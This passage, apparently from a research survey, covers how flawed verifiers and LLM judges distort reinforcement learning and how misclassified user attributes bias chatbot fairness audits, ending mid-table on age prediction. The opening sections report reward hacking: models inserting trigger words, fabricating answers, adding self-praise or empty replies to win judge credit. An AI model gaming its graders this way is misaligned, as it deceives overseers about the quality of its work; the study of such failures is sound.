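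In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied such errors on sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where they knew every right answer. They altered a perfect verifier so that it also accepted any response containing a chosen word. With correct rewards, accuracy reached 85.6%. When the word was "Certainly", the model began its answers with it but mostly still reasoned properly, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When the word was "python", the model wrote code that it couldn't run, followed by an invented answer, and accuracy fell to 0.6%.

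The outcome depended largely on how often the trigger appeared before training and whether responses containing it tended to be better or worse than average. A common trigger associated with bad answers led to collapse, while a rare one faded because the correct rewards worked against it. Rare triggers associated with good answers became more common as those answers did.

False rejections did less damage. Egashira and colleagues made the verifier reject every answer written in English, which at first meant nearly every answer. Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese, and Olmo 3 7B learned to insert repetitive English words that kept the software from detecting the language correctly. Both models' accuracy then improved, though later than usual.

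The verifier's initial error rate poorly predicted the results of training. One verifier accepted answers that were slightly too high or too low. Another accepted errors in only one direction, so it made fewer mistakes at the start, but training with it gave worse results because it steadily pushed the model's answers in that direction. Gupta and Joshi describe a related problem, in which a verifier's specificity fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the model it was checking became stronger.

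### Judges and rubrics under pressure

LLM judges can also be triggered to accept bad responses. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a judge tended to accept responses that only opened as if reasoning would follow, and after training, 94% of the model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". In another, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly because the model learned to give empty answers, which the judge accepted.

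Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a model is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added one known bias at a time in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. One judge scored each response against a rubric, and a second added 0.5 if the response had an irrelevant feature, such as a particular word, a fixed format or self-praise. In six of eight experiments, the score without the bonus eventually stalled or fell while the total score kept rising. On instruction-following tasks, the model began exploiting the bonus for favoured words at about step 116 of training and the bonus for self-praise at step 478. Early in training, successful responses had contained favoured words slightly more often than unsuccessful ones, and self-praise less often, which fits Egashira and colleagues' findings on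 rare triggers.

Training with the self-praise bonus lowered the model's score on the medical benchmark HealthBench from 42.8 to 36.1, whereas the same training without the bonus raised it to 47.4. Similar self-praise misled the judge in *AdvancedIF* (2025), where models trained on rubrics began adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to their answers. The developers solved the problem by adding two criteria for detecting such tricks to every rubric.

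A better judge helps a lot. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained the same model with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they counted how many of the judge's newly credited rubric criteria a panel of three frontier models unanimously rejected.

| Training judge | Wrong credits, medical questions | Wrong credits, science questions |
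|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Before training, the two judges had agreed with the panel on 83% and 92% of medical criteria, so one would hardly expect such a difference. Most of the weak judge's mistakes were ordinary. It gave credit when a response met only half of a two-part criterion or discussed the right topic without making the required point.

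Even the better judge could not make up for a flawed rubric. Using the rubric, the frontier models preferred the trained model's medical answers to the original model's on 86% of prompts, but when asked without it which answers were better overall, they preferred the original's on 78%. Training had made the answers more complete but also much longer and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, and very little penalized errors or padding. Labels can therefore be correct by the stated criteria and still train the wrong behaviour. The standard was again set by models, so the panel may make some of the same mistakes as the judges it was checking.

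OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a commercial example. OpenAI had trained its models with a reward for an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, this reward gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 67% of those that mentioned goblins. The mentions also became more common in responses without that personality, even though the reward had never applied to them. OpenAI suspects a feedback loop in which it reused outputs that mentioned goblins as training examples for later models. It eventually removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training and showed the same tendency.

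Additional trusted labels can help if they are used during training. Egashira and colleagues replaced their flawed verifier with a perfect one at regular intervals. In runs where accuracy had only levelled off, using the perfect verifier on one step in ten restored most of the lost accuracy. When the trigger was "python", training still collapsed at that rate, and preventing the collapse required the perfect verifier on every second step. In most of these runs, the model kept using the trigger word but learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

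For tasks without a perfect verifier, the nearest equivalent is to have people label the model's latest responses during training. Developers can also look for warning signs that need no labels. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how closely the model's ordinary answers resembled those it gave when it could see the rubric. With the weak judge, this resemblance stopped growing around when the panel's scores peaked, while the judge's scores kept rising almost to the end of training.

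## What happens when an inferred attribute is treated as observed?

Suppose the company wants to know whether its chatbot refuses requests from one group of users more often than from other users. It logs every refusal, so the outcome is recorded without error. But it has no record of who belongs to the group, so it uses a classifier to guess each user's membership.

Wrong guesses put refusals in the wrong group, so each guessed group mixes the two real ones, and its refusal rate is an average of theirs. Two numbers describe the mixture: the *positive predictive value* (PPV, or precision), which is the share of guessed members who are members, and the *negative predictive value* (NPV), which is the share of guessed outsiders who are outsiders.

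Say each user makes one request, and the chatbot refuses 10% of members and 4% of outsiders. The PPV is 0.70 and the NPV is 0.95. If the classifier's mistakes have nothing to do with refusals, the company will measure

guessed members: 0.70 × 10% + 0.30 × 4% = 8.2%

guessed outsiders: 0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 4% = 4.3%

The measured gap is 3.9 points instead of 6. For any true rates μ₁ and μ₀,

measured gap = [PPV × μ₁ + (1 − PPV) × μ₀] − [(1 − NPV) × μ₁ + NPV × μ₀]

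= (PPV + NPV − 1)(μ₁ − μ₀).

The first factor is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one whose guesses are unrelated to the attribute. It resembles sensitivity + specificity − 1, the factor by which a gap shrinks when a judge mislabels the outcome, but it also depends on how common the group is. If a classifier has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, and 20% of users belong to the group, the measured gap is 75% of the true one. If only 2% belong, it is 24%, because most of the users the classifier places in the group don't belong to it. The classifier's overall accuracy is still higher when the group is smaller (95% against 92%).

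A company that knows the PPV and NPV can reverse the shrinkage by dividing 3.9 by 0.65, but only if the classifier makes the same mistakes about refused users as about everyone else.

### When the errors depend on the outcome

An error is *differential* if its rate depends on the outcome or group under study. This can easily happen when a classifier infers group membership from whole conversations. Users who are refused may rephrase, argue or complain, and the classifier might wrongly label them as members because of it.

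Differential error can make refusal rates appear to differ between groups when they don't. Suppose 20% of 10,000 users belong to the group, and the chatbot refuses 6% of both members and outsiders. The classifier correctly identifies 80% of members. It wrongly includes 5% of the outsiders whose requests the chatbot accepted, but 25% of the outsiders whose requests the chatbot refused.

| | Refused | Not refused | Refusal rate |
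|---|---|---|---|
| True members | 120 | 1,880 | 6.0% |
| True outsiders | 480 | 7,520 | 6.0% |
| Guessed members | 216 | 1,880 | 10.3% |
| Guessed outsiders | 384 | 7,520 | 4.9% |

Although the classifier labels 91% of users correctly, the company would report a gap of 5.4 points, with a margin of error of 1.4, where none exists. Dividing that gap by PPV + NPV − 1 increases it to 7.6 points.

Errors in an explanatory variable can reverse the sign of an estimated effect as well as shrink it. In one simulation in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan, 2023), a classifier that was right 74% of the time made differential errors, and the naive estimate had the wrong sign. Many researchers believe that such errors only make effects look smaller, so that any effect they find must be real. The paper calls this a misconception, though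 it is true of a simple linear regression with one explanatory variable and errors that follow no pattern.

TeBlunthuis and colleagues also give a real example using Perspective, a widely used classifier of toxic language. It agreed with people on 92% of news-site comments, but it was more likely to wrongly flag comments in which the writers disclosed their race or ethnicity. When the researchers used its labels to help explain which comments contained such disclosures, they could no longer detect a direct relationship between disclosure and likes, even though the dataset recorded the number of likes.

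Even random errors in one variable can thus distort the results for another. Suppose that refusals depend only on group membership, as in the first example, and that half of members but only a tenth of outsiders use the company's mobile app. To see whether the app affects refusals, the company compares users within the same guessed group. Among guessed members, 92% of app users are really members, compared with 56% of non-users. The refusal rate is therefore 9.5% for app users and 7.4% for non-users, so the app seems to cause refusals.

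### Regressions on AI-generated variables

Social scientists often use a model to create a variable from text or images, then use that variable to explain something else. *Automatic Locally Robust GMM with Machine-Learning-Generated Regressors* (Escanciano and Pérez-Izquierdo, 2023) cites an estimate by Knox and colleagues that about two thirds of recent computational work in political science does this. TeBlunthuis and colleagues reviewed 48 studies that used text classifiers and found only one that corrected for the classifier's errors.

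Battaglia, Christensen and colleagues (2024), in *Inference for Regression with Variables Generated by AI or Machine Learning*, worked out what happens to the confidence intervals. Economists had mostly worried that the intervals would be too narrow. In fact, when the errors are small, the intervals have about the right width but the wrong centre. For a yes-or-no variable with no other variables in the regression, their result implies that the coefficient shrinks by a fraction of roughly

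f / (p(1 − p)),

where p is the share of items that are truly positive and f is the share of all items that are false positives. The formula assumes that false positives and false negatives are equally common and that the errors are not differential.

Even a very accurate classifier can make confidence intervals misleading in a large dataset. Battaglia and colleagues simulated 25,000 items, of which 54% were positive and 1.2% had the wrong label. The true coefficient was 2. The formula predicts an estimate of about 1.95, and with so many items the margin of error is only about 0.03, smaller than the bias. The naive 95% intervals contained the true value about 5% of the time. Because the bias stays the same while the interval narrows in proportion to 1/√n, where n here is the number of items in the regression, they suggest reporting √n × f as a warning sign, though it was only about 1 in this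 simulation.

They then looked at 1.27 million US job adverts from January 2022. A language model had labelled each advert as offering remote work or not, and its labels had matched human labels 98% of the time in a test on 4,050 adverts. For each occupation, they estimated a coefficient for the difference in pay between remote and other jobs. The average size of these coefficients was 0.226 without a correction and 0.337 with one. Only 17% of the uncorrected coefficients fell inside the corrected 95% intervals.

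The correction is surprisingly large for such an accurate classifier. The likely reason is that in many occupations few jobs are remote, so a few false positives make up a large share of the adverts labelled remote. Nobody knows the true coefficients, and the corrected figures may also be wrong, because the false-positive rate in a general test set may not hold within each occupation.

Duan and Pelger got even worse results in *Inference with AI-Generated Covariates*, a presentation for a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) conference. In three simulations with different patterns of AI error, naive 95% intervals contained the true value 0%, 0% and 1.6% of the time.

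One study used real headlines to test whether positive news about a company predicts its share price the next month. Four GPT models rated 260,000 headlines, using three prompts each. The 12 sets of ratings gave coefficients from 0.083 to 0.226, so a researcher could have nearly tripled the result by choosing a different model or prompt. After correction with human labels for about 5% of the data, the estimate was 0.312, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.61. That interval includes all 12 uncorrected estimates, so the data don't establish how wrong those were. But human labels alone gave an interval almost twice as wide.

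The models agreed with people on 75% to 86% of the labelled headlines. Duan and Pelger warn against the common practice of reporting an agreement rate like this and then running the naive regression, because the human labels then have no effect on the estimate.

### Learning the true attribute for a random sample

The most dependable remedy is to find out the true attribute for a random sample of users. Kluger and colleagues use such a sample in a method called *Predict-Then-Debias*:

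1. Estimate the gap, or any regression coefficient, in the large dataset using the guesses.
2. Estimate it twice in the trusted sample, once with the true attributes and once with the guesses.
3. Add the difference between those two estimates to the first one.

In the false-gap example, step 1 gives a gap of 5.4 points. On average, step 2 gives a gap of 0 with the true attributes and 5.4 with the guesses, so the corrected gap is 0. The method can handle differential error because it needs no assumption about why the classifier makes mistakes.

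Kluger and colleagues use the same idea as PPI but correct the final estimate instead of the loss. PPI++ can fail when the explanatory variables are inferred. In a regression, these variables determine how the loss curves, and subtracting a loss based on inferred values can leave a function with no minimum. Kluger and colleagues avoid this by running ordinary regressions and combining the results. They get a confidence interval by repeatedly resampling the data and redoing the calculation, so analysts don't need a new formula for each kind of regression.

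They tested the method on house prices, using satellite images to predict nighttime light and road density. Each of 10,000 simulations had 40,000 locations, only 1,500 of which had true measurements. The naive method consistently overestimated the effect of light. Using only the 1,500 locations gave unbiased estimates, but they varied so much that some were further from the truth than the naive ones. Predict-Then-Debias estimates were approximately unbiased and varied less.

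As with PPI, applying the full correction can add more noise than it removes. Suppose the company learns the true attributes of another 500 random users. If it uses only those users, its margin of error for the gap is 5.2 points. Predict-Then-Debias gives 6.1 points with the full correction and 4.6 with the best weight on the guesses. Compared with human labels alone, the full correction made intervals about three times as wide in Duan and Pelger's simulations, while using the data to choose the weights and the items to label usually made them about 30% narrower.

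These margins on the difference between groups are still large because only about 100 of the 500 users are members, and the chatbot refuses about six of them. To reduce the margin to 2 points, the company would need to know the true attributes of about 2,800 users.

The method also fails if the trusted sample isn't random or its attributes are wrong. If the users who agree to state their attributes are unusual, the classifier's errors on them may differ from its errors on everyone else.

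### Modelling the classifier's errors

Another approach is to model the errors. Battaglia and colleagues' simpler correction estimates the false-positive rate from a trusted sample, uses it to calculate the bias, and shifts the interval to correct for that bias. In the simulation with 25,000 items, 1,000 trusted labels were enough to bring coverage close to 95%. But the calculation assumes that the errors are unrelated to the outcome once the true attribute is known. If the company applied this correction to the false gap of 5.4 points, the gap would become larger.

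*Joint modelling* is more flexible. It simultaneously estimates how common the attribute is and how the outcome and the classifier's prediction each depend on it. When a user's true attribute is unknown, the model weights both possible values by how well they fit the prediction and the outcome. To handle differential error, the analyst lets the classifier's error rates also depend on the outcome.

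About 76% of all guessed members really are members, but the figure is 80% for users whose requests the chatbot accepted and only 44% for those it refused. A model that applies 76% to every guessed member will put too many refused users in the group, creating a false gap between the groups' refusal rates. If it uses the separate figures, and does the same for guessed outsiders, it recovers the true refusal rate of 6% for both groups. The separate figures are hard to estimate because a random sample of 500 users would contain only about 11 refused users whom the classifier guessed to be members. The company could learn more by oversampling refused users and adjusting for their higher chance of selection.

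Battaglia and colleagues also used a joint model to reanalyse a study of 916 chief executives. The original researchers had used diaries to estimate how far each executive behaved like a "leader" rather than a "manager", and then related this index to the company's sales. With the full diaries, the usual method and the joint model both gave a coefficient of about 0.40. When Battaglia and colleagues kept only a tenth of each diary, the index became much noisier. The usual method's estimate fell to 0.21, with an interval that included zero, while the joint model gave 0.44, with an interval from 0.15 to 0.71.

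A joint model can give wrong results if the analyst specifies any part of it incorrectly, for example by leaving out a variable that affects the classifier's errors. It can also take a lot of computing power.

*Multiple imputation* treats the true attribute as missing data. The analyst builds a model to predict the attribute from the guess, the outcome and any other variables, then draws a plausible value for every user. Repeating this gives several complete datasets. The analyst runs the regression on each and combines the results. The spread between the results reflects uncertainty about who belongs to which group.

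TeBlunthuis and colleagues compared these methods in simulations with 100 to 400 trusted labels. When errors in an explanatory variable were differential, only joint modelling and multiple imputation gave unbiased estimates, and joint modelling was more precise. A method that used only a classifier's overall error rates, often all that a developer publishes, left some bias in every scenario. Joint modelling did best partly because the researchers had generated the data themselves and could specify the right model.

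Multiple imputation has a weaker guarantee than Predict-Then-Debias, since its intervals are valid only if the imputation model is correct. Kluger and colleagues cite experiments by Proctor and colleagues in which some 95% intervals from multiple imputation contained the true value less than 80% of the time. A common mistake is to leave the outcome out of the imputation model. In the first example, if a fifth of users were members, drawing each user's attribute from the PPV and NPV alone would shrink the true 6-point gap to an average of 2.8 points.

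### Are probabilities better than yes-or-no guesses?

Most classifiers can output a probability instead of a yes-or-no guess, and an analyst can use the probability in two ways. *Weighting* counts a user with a 70% probability of belonging to a group as 0.7 of a member and 0.3 of a non-member. The analyst can also enter the probability in the regression in place of the true attribute.

Treating an inferred attribute as observed can produce large errors, even if the underlying probabilities are perfectly calibrated (70% of the users given a 70% probability of membership are members). *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with two neighbourhoods of 100 people. The rich one has 70 people from group a and 30 from group b, and the poor one has the reverse. A bank approves loans for everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, so the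 true gap in approval rates between the groups is 40 percentage points. Assuming that everyone belongs to their neighbourhood's majority group gives a gap of 100 points.

The table compares this with the first chatbot example, again assuming that a fifth of users are members.

| | Chatbot refusals | Bank loans |
|---|---|---|
| True gap | 6 points | 40 points |
| Yes-or-no guesses | 3.9 points | 100 points |
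| Weighting by probability | 2.8 points | 40 points |
| Probability in the regression | 6 points | 250 points |

Weighting assumes that, among people with the same estimated probability of having the attribute, the outcome is unrelated to whether they actually have it. This holds for the bank, which treats all neighbours alike, but not for the chatbot, which refuses members more often than outsiders with the same estimated probability.

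Putting the probability in the regression requires almost the opposite condition, that among people with the same true attribute, the outcome is unrelated to whatever the classifier used to make its guess. The chatbot example meets this condition, but the bank example doesn't, because the classifier used the neighbourhood, which also determines who gets a loan. The probability of belonging to group a is 40 percentage points higher in the rich neighbourhood than in the poor one, and the approval rate is 100 points higher, so the regression predicts an impossible 250-point gap in approval between a probability of 0 and a probability of 1.

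Weighting is therefore a poor way to look for discrimination. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) points out that weighting is necessarily biased if a decision still depends on people's group after accounting for the features the classifier used. If similar people from one group get fewer loans, weighting understates the gap. In about 17 million US mortgage applications, Chen and colleagues found that weighting understated racial gaps and yes-or-no guesses overstated them.

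However, weighting could suit some audits of AI systems. Chen and colleagues note that its assumption holds automatically when an algorithm makes the decision and the classifier uses all of the algorithm's inputs. A chatbot that receives only a user's messages can't treat members and outsiders differently when their messages are identical. Weighting would work if the classifier used the same messages and gave accurate probabilities for them. The company can partly check the probabilities in a trusted sample by comparing their average among refused users with the share of those users who are members. In the example of the false gap, a classifier that gave every guessed member a 76% probability would fail this test, since only 44% of the guessed members who were refused are members.

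Putting probabilities in the regression is a form of *regression calibration*, which also fails when errors are differential. In TeBlunthuis and colleagues' simulations, one version was nearly as biased as the naive estimate when there were few trusted labels. Battaglia and colleagues found that, with 1,000 trusted labels and 25,000 items, related methods gave intervals much too narrow because the methods ignored uncertainty in the calibration. Escanciano and Pérez-Izquierdo show that machine-learned probabilities cause similar problems when later steps treat them as known. Their correction accounts for how errors in the first step affect each later one, and it removed 85% to 95% of the bias in simulations.

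### Correcting without trusted labels

Sometimes nobody can supply the true attribute. Canen and Enamorado (2026), in *When Predictions Become Regressors*, proposed a correction in August that needs no trusted labels:

1. Randomly split the texts into two halves.
2. For each text in the first half, find the most similar text in the second, without looking at the outcomes.
3. Have the model score both texts.
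4. Divide the covariance between the second text's score and the outcome by the covariance between the two scores.

The second score is an *instrumental variable*. It is related to the first because the texts are similar. If the model's errors on the two texts are independent, they don't affect either covariance on average, so the ratio gives the coefficient without the shrinkage. Yang, McFowland and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving Reliable Causal Inference with Data-Mined Variables*, had earlier applied a similar method to a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. They used some trees' predictions as instruments for another's, but needed trusted labels to discard trees that made the same mistakes.

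In Canen and Enamorado's simulations with 20,000 texts and moderate noise, the typical error in a coefficient of −2 fell from 0.68 to 0.17. They also reanalysed a study of whether Chinese companies facing more political risk spent more on fighting poverty after a government campaign began. The main coefficient rose from 0.016 to 0.021, but the margin of error more than doubled, to about 0.014, so the increase could easily be due to chance.

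The correction depends on the errors being independent, but a classifier that mistakes complaints for a sign of group membership will probably make the same mistake about the most similar conversation in the other half of the data. When the researchers gave all the texts a shared error, the typical error in the coefficient was 0.92 with the correction and 1.01 without it. The method also treats the model's average score for a given text as the truth, so it removes random variation but not a consistent misreading. Finally, it assumes that the errors average zero whatever the true value. An imperfect classifier can't meet this assumption for a yes-or-no attribute, because its errors are always too low for members and too high for non-members.

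## How reliable are conclusions about groups of users whose traits are inferred?

Chatbot companies rarely know a user's race or gender, and the age they have on file may be false. But they need this information to protect minors and to check whether their models treat some groups worse than others, so they infer it from names or behaviour.

US lenders and their regulators have faced this problem for longer. Lenders may not discriminate by race, but for credit cards and car loans they generally can't require applicants to state their race. A federal regulator therefore estimated borrowers' race from their surnames and addresses. Chen and colleagues note that this method supported a $98 million fine against a large car lender, even though studies found that it tended to exaggerate racial gaps.

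### Giving the same user a different name

In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tested whether six of the company's models answer differently depending on the user's name. They took the opening messages of real chats and generated new responses as if the users had other first names. They used 30 names to compare women with men, and 320 to compare Asian, Black and Hispanic users with white ones.

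The researchers then gave GPT-4o pairs of responses to the same message without showing which name had produced which response. They asked it whether giving one response to a woman and the other to a man, for example, would represent a harmful stereotype, and if so, who would get which response. The data are composite in two ways, because a name stands in for gender or race and an AI label stands in for a human judgment.

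A chatbot's answers vary at random, so some pairs will look stereotyped by chance. If a chatbot suggests a teaching project half the time and an engineering project the other half, whatever the name, then in a quarter of pairs the woman will get teaching and the man engineering, and in another quarter the reverse will happen. The researchers subtracted the second rate from the first, which gives zero in this case.

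The net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% on random chats and below 1% on each of 66 common tasks for every model except the oldest, GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose rate exceeded 2% on story writing. The researchers found no significant differences in response quality by gender or race.

How far can one trust GPT-4o's ratings? The researchers had 40 people rate each of about 50 pairs per comparison:

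| Comparison | Correlation between GPT-4o's ratings and the average human rating | Ratings that pointed the same way |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.86 | 90% |
| Asian and white users | 0.75 | 68% |
| Black and white users | 0.67 | 74% |
| Hispanic and white users | 0.34 | 42% |

The last correlation is very uncertain because it comes from 43 pairs, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.58. The choice of judge also mattered for that comparison. Llama 3.1 405B reached 0.69 on it but did about as well as GPT-4o on the others.

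If these correlations held in ordinary chats, AI ratings could reduce the number of human ratings needed to measure gender stereotypes by about 74%, but by only 12% for the Hispanic comparison. The real reductions are probably smaller, because the researchers picked pairs from across the whole range of GPT-4o's ratings. Nearly all ordinary pairs would score close to zero, which leaves much less variation for the AI and human ratings to share.

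In one pair of responses, the user had asked what RLHF was. "Jun" got a correct explanation of reinforcement learning with human feedback, but "Brady" was told that it stood for "right lower hemi-flatus", a way of passing gas. On a scale from −1 to 1, GPT-4o gave this pair 1.00, the highest possible rating for a harmful stereotype about Asian and white users, while the average human rating was −0.07. Perhaps GPT-4o's rating reflected the stereotype that Asian people are good with technology, while most people saw only a wrong answer.

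GPT-4o was even more sensitive in an earlier version of the test. When the researchers showed it which group received which response, it labeled nearly any difference a harmful stereotype, and often did so again after they swapped the groups. Hiding the groups reduced this problem.

Eloundou and colleagues used the human ratings to check GPT-4o's estimates but not to correct them. The results for gender are therefore more reliable than those for race. For Hispanic users, the researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether GPT-4o found fewer stereotypes because ChatGPT was less biased or because GPT-4o was a worse judge.

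### What a name can and can't show

The researchers assigned the names before the model answered, so an answer could not affect which group it went into. This avoids the false gaps that can arise when a classifier guesses users' traits from whole conversations, and it makes the experiment a good test of how a name affects the model's answers.

The name study is a weaker test of how ChatGPT treats women or Black users in general. People from different groups also write differently and ask about different things, and swapping names on the same message can't detect bias caused by those differences. Eloundou and colleagues cite a study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues in which GPT-4 gave less accurate answers when a profile described the user as less educated or less proficient in English. At the time of the name study, ChatGPT had access to a user's name in only about 15% of chats.

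The study also shows that models respond to traits they infer, since the only personal detail the researchers gave the chatbot was a first name. When GPT-4o mini wrote stories, GPT-4o judged that the version for a woman's name was more likely to use female pronouns for the main character, by 52.7% to 47.3%. Across all chats, it judged that users with women's names got the simpler language in 52.1% of pairs, counting ties as half. This second result is uncertain because GPT-4o's ratings of simplicity had a correlation of only 0.48 with people's. Some adjustments are easier to see. For example, a model might recommend an Asian restaurant to a user with an Asian-sounding name.

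How much a model adjusts its responses to a user's name depends on its training and on how it gets the name. The late stages of training, including reinforcement learning, reduced the rate of harmful gender stereotypes by a factor of roughly 3 to 12 in the models and tasks compared. In GPT-4o mini, stereotype ratings were about twice as high when the name came from ChatGPT's memory feature as when it came from a profile the user had written, so an audit that used only profiles would have missed much of the effect.

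### Usage statistics by inferred gender and age

OpenAI also infers users' gender from their names. According to its report *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026), people with typically feminine names made up more than half of the users whose gender it could infer. People under 35 still sent the most messages, but older users' share was growing.

The announcement links to a description of how OpenAI infers gender, but doesn't give error rates for gender or age, or the share of users whose gender OpenAI couldn't infer. When a figure is near 50%, errors nearly cancel if women and men are misclassified at the same rate, but unequal rates could change the headline. If the method recognized 95% of women and wrongly counted 10% of men as women, a user base that was 48% women would appear to be 50.8% women.

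The trend is more reliable than the level as long as the error rates stay the same. They may change, because a method based on names may work better in some countries than in others, and the countries that rose fastest in OpenAI's ranking of messages per person include Japan, Tanzania and Myanmar.

### Why guessed race can exaggerate a gap

Random errors in a guessed attribute make the gap between two groups look smaller, but lending studies found gaps that were exaggerated. Chen and colleagues traced the exaggeration partly to the use of a cutoff. For example, an analyst might count people as Black only if their estimated probability of being Black is above 80%, do the same for other groups, and drop everyone who doesn't reach the cutoff for any group.

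In US mortgage data, raising the probability cutoff for assigning applicants a race or ethnicity made the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones look larger. A 50% cutoff left 6.5% of applicants unclassified, and a 90% cutoff left 63%. The method based its probabilities on the racial make-up of each neighbourhood, so the applicants it confidently labelled Black lived in mostly Black neighbourhoods, where incomes and approval rates tended to be lower. Black applicants in mixed neighbourhoods did better, but the method dropped them or counted them in another group.

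Chen and colleagues' alternative, weighting people by their probabilities, drops nobody. Its only source of bias is a difference in how the lender treats members of different groups who live in the same neighbourhood. In a large sample, the error in a group's estimated approval rate is

−(average covariance between membership and approval within neighbourhoods) / (the group's share of applicants).

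Chen and colleagues give a second version of their example with a rich neighbourhood (70 people from group a and 30 from group b) and a poor one (the reverse). This time the bank favours group b within each neighbourhood, approving 80% of b and 70% of a in the rich one, and 30% of b and 20% of a in the poor one. Group a still has a higher approval rate overall because more of its members live in the rich neighbourhood.

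| Method | Gap in approval rates, a minus b |
|---|---|
| True groups | 10 points |
| Everyone assigned to the neighbourhood's majority | 46 points |
| Weighting by probability | 18.4 points |

Weighting overstates the gap here because the bank favours group b among neighbours. In the mortgage data it understated the gap, because most people lived in neighbourhoods where white applicants did better than their Black or Hispanic neighbours. An auditor who is confident that a lender doesn't favour the minority among neighbours can therefore treat the weighted gap as a lower limit on the true gap, apart from sampling error.

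### Why it can also hide one

A regression on guessed race can err in either direction. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, separated the two effects using records of about 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their own race. They guessed each voter's race from first name, surname and address, then assigned each voter the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and gender in the same ZIP code.

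The table shows how much higher each group's average monthly premium was than white voters'. For the middle column, the researchers replaced every premium with the average for the voter's true race, then compared the groups by guessed race. This column gives the gaps we would expect if wrong guesses mixed the groups but were otherwise unrelated to premiums.

| Group | Self-reported race | Mixing alone | Guessed race |
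|---|---|---|---|
| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |

Mislabelling mixes the groups, which shrinks every gap between their averages. About 22% of the voters the method labelled Black were white, which lowered the average for that group, and about 11% of those it labelled white were Black, which raised the average for the white group. Because white voters are the majority, their average has the most influence on the mixture and pulls the minority estimates towards it.

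The actual errors were correlated with premiums because the method relies partly on address. It is more likely to label people Black in mostly Black areas, and premiums also vary by area. For Black voters, mixing reduced the gap by $0.94, but the correlation between errors and premiums increased it by $1.71. For Hispanic and Asian voters, the second effect was too small to offset the first.

Chen and colleagues' results fit the same explanation. Mixing groups pulls estimates towards the majority, while errors connected to the outcome can shift them either way. In the mortgage data, the effect of these errors was strong enough to exaggerate the gap. Adjusting for other variables doesn't necessarily solve this. After Xin and colleagues controlled for age, gender and local income, poverty and unemployment, the gap between Black and white voters was still about 30% larger with guessed race than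 with self-reported race.

The insurance data probably make the second effect look stronger than it usually is. Within a ZIP code, premiums in this dataset vary only with age and gender, so a voter's address strongly influences both the guess and the outcome. The overlap would be smaller in data on the prices that individual customers pay.

In a chatbot audit, the direction of the error depends largely on the classifier's input. Guessing gender from a first name alone is more likely to understate a real gap, while guessing it from conversations is more likely to create a false one.

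An auditor may learn very little about the true gap from guesses alone. Xin and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Kallus and colleagues that such data generally fit a range of disparities. In the bank example, an auditor without the true groups would know only that the bank approved 73 of 100 people in the rich neighbourhood and 27 of 100 in the poor one. The gap could range from 94 points in favour of group a, if as many of these approvals as possible went to that group, to 14 points in favour of group b, if as many as possible went to group b.

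### When the guess decides which safeguards apply

ChatGPT uses an estimate of each user's age to decide how to treat them. In *Building towards age prediction* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it puts teen safety ahead of privacy and freedom when they conflict. It began predicting ages on its consumer plans in January 2026. According to *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the model uses how long the account has existed, the times of day the user is usually active, usage patterns over time and the user's stated age. OpenAI's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics a user talks about.

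OpenAI automatically places accounts that seem to belong to someone under 18 in a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, which it launched under its current name in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). This version reduces content such as graphic violence, sexual or romantic role play and advice that promotes unhealthy dieting. The age prediction can override the date of birth a user gave, and a new prediction can move an account out of the adult version. When OpenAI is unsure of someone's age or has incomplete information, it applies the teen safeguards.

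Adults whom the system has moved into the teen version can appeal through Persona, an identity-verification company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both. Other users may not be able to verify their age, since verification isn't available for every account, according to the help page. Once someone has verified their age, OpenAI stops predicting it.

The only public figure for the system's accuracy seems to be that it classified about 12% of minors as adults. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* and Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* both cite the same Wall Street Journal report for this figure, so they aren't independent evidence for it. The Decoder's article adds that the rate was this high "at times" and that ChatGPT had about 100 million users under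 18 each week. At that rate, the system would classify about 12 million of them as adults.

Neither article explains how OpenAI measured the error or knew the users' true ages. The system may also have improved since the March 2026 report, but OpenAI's January announcement and its help page in November give no error rate. After the August launch, it was still unknown how well OpenAI detects teenagers who are logged out or gave a false age, according to Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*.

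The 12% also means little without the rate of the opposite error. A system that treated everyone as a minor would never miss one. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in the teen version, but not how many there are. Suppose that 10% of users are minors and that the system wrongly classifies 12% of minors and 5% of adults. Out of 1,000 users, the results would be:

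| | Treated as under 18 | Treated as adult |
|---|---|---|
| Minors | 88 | 12 |
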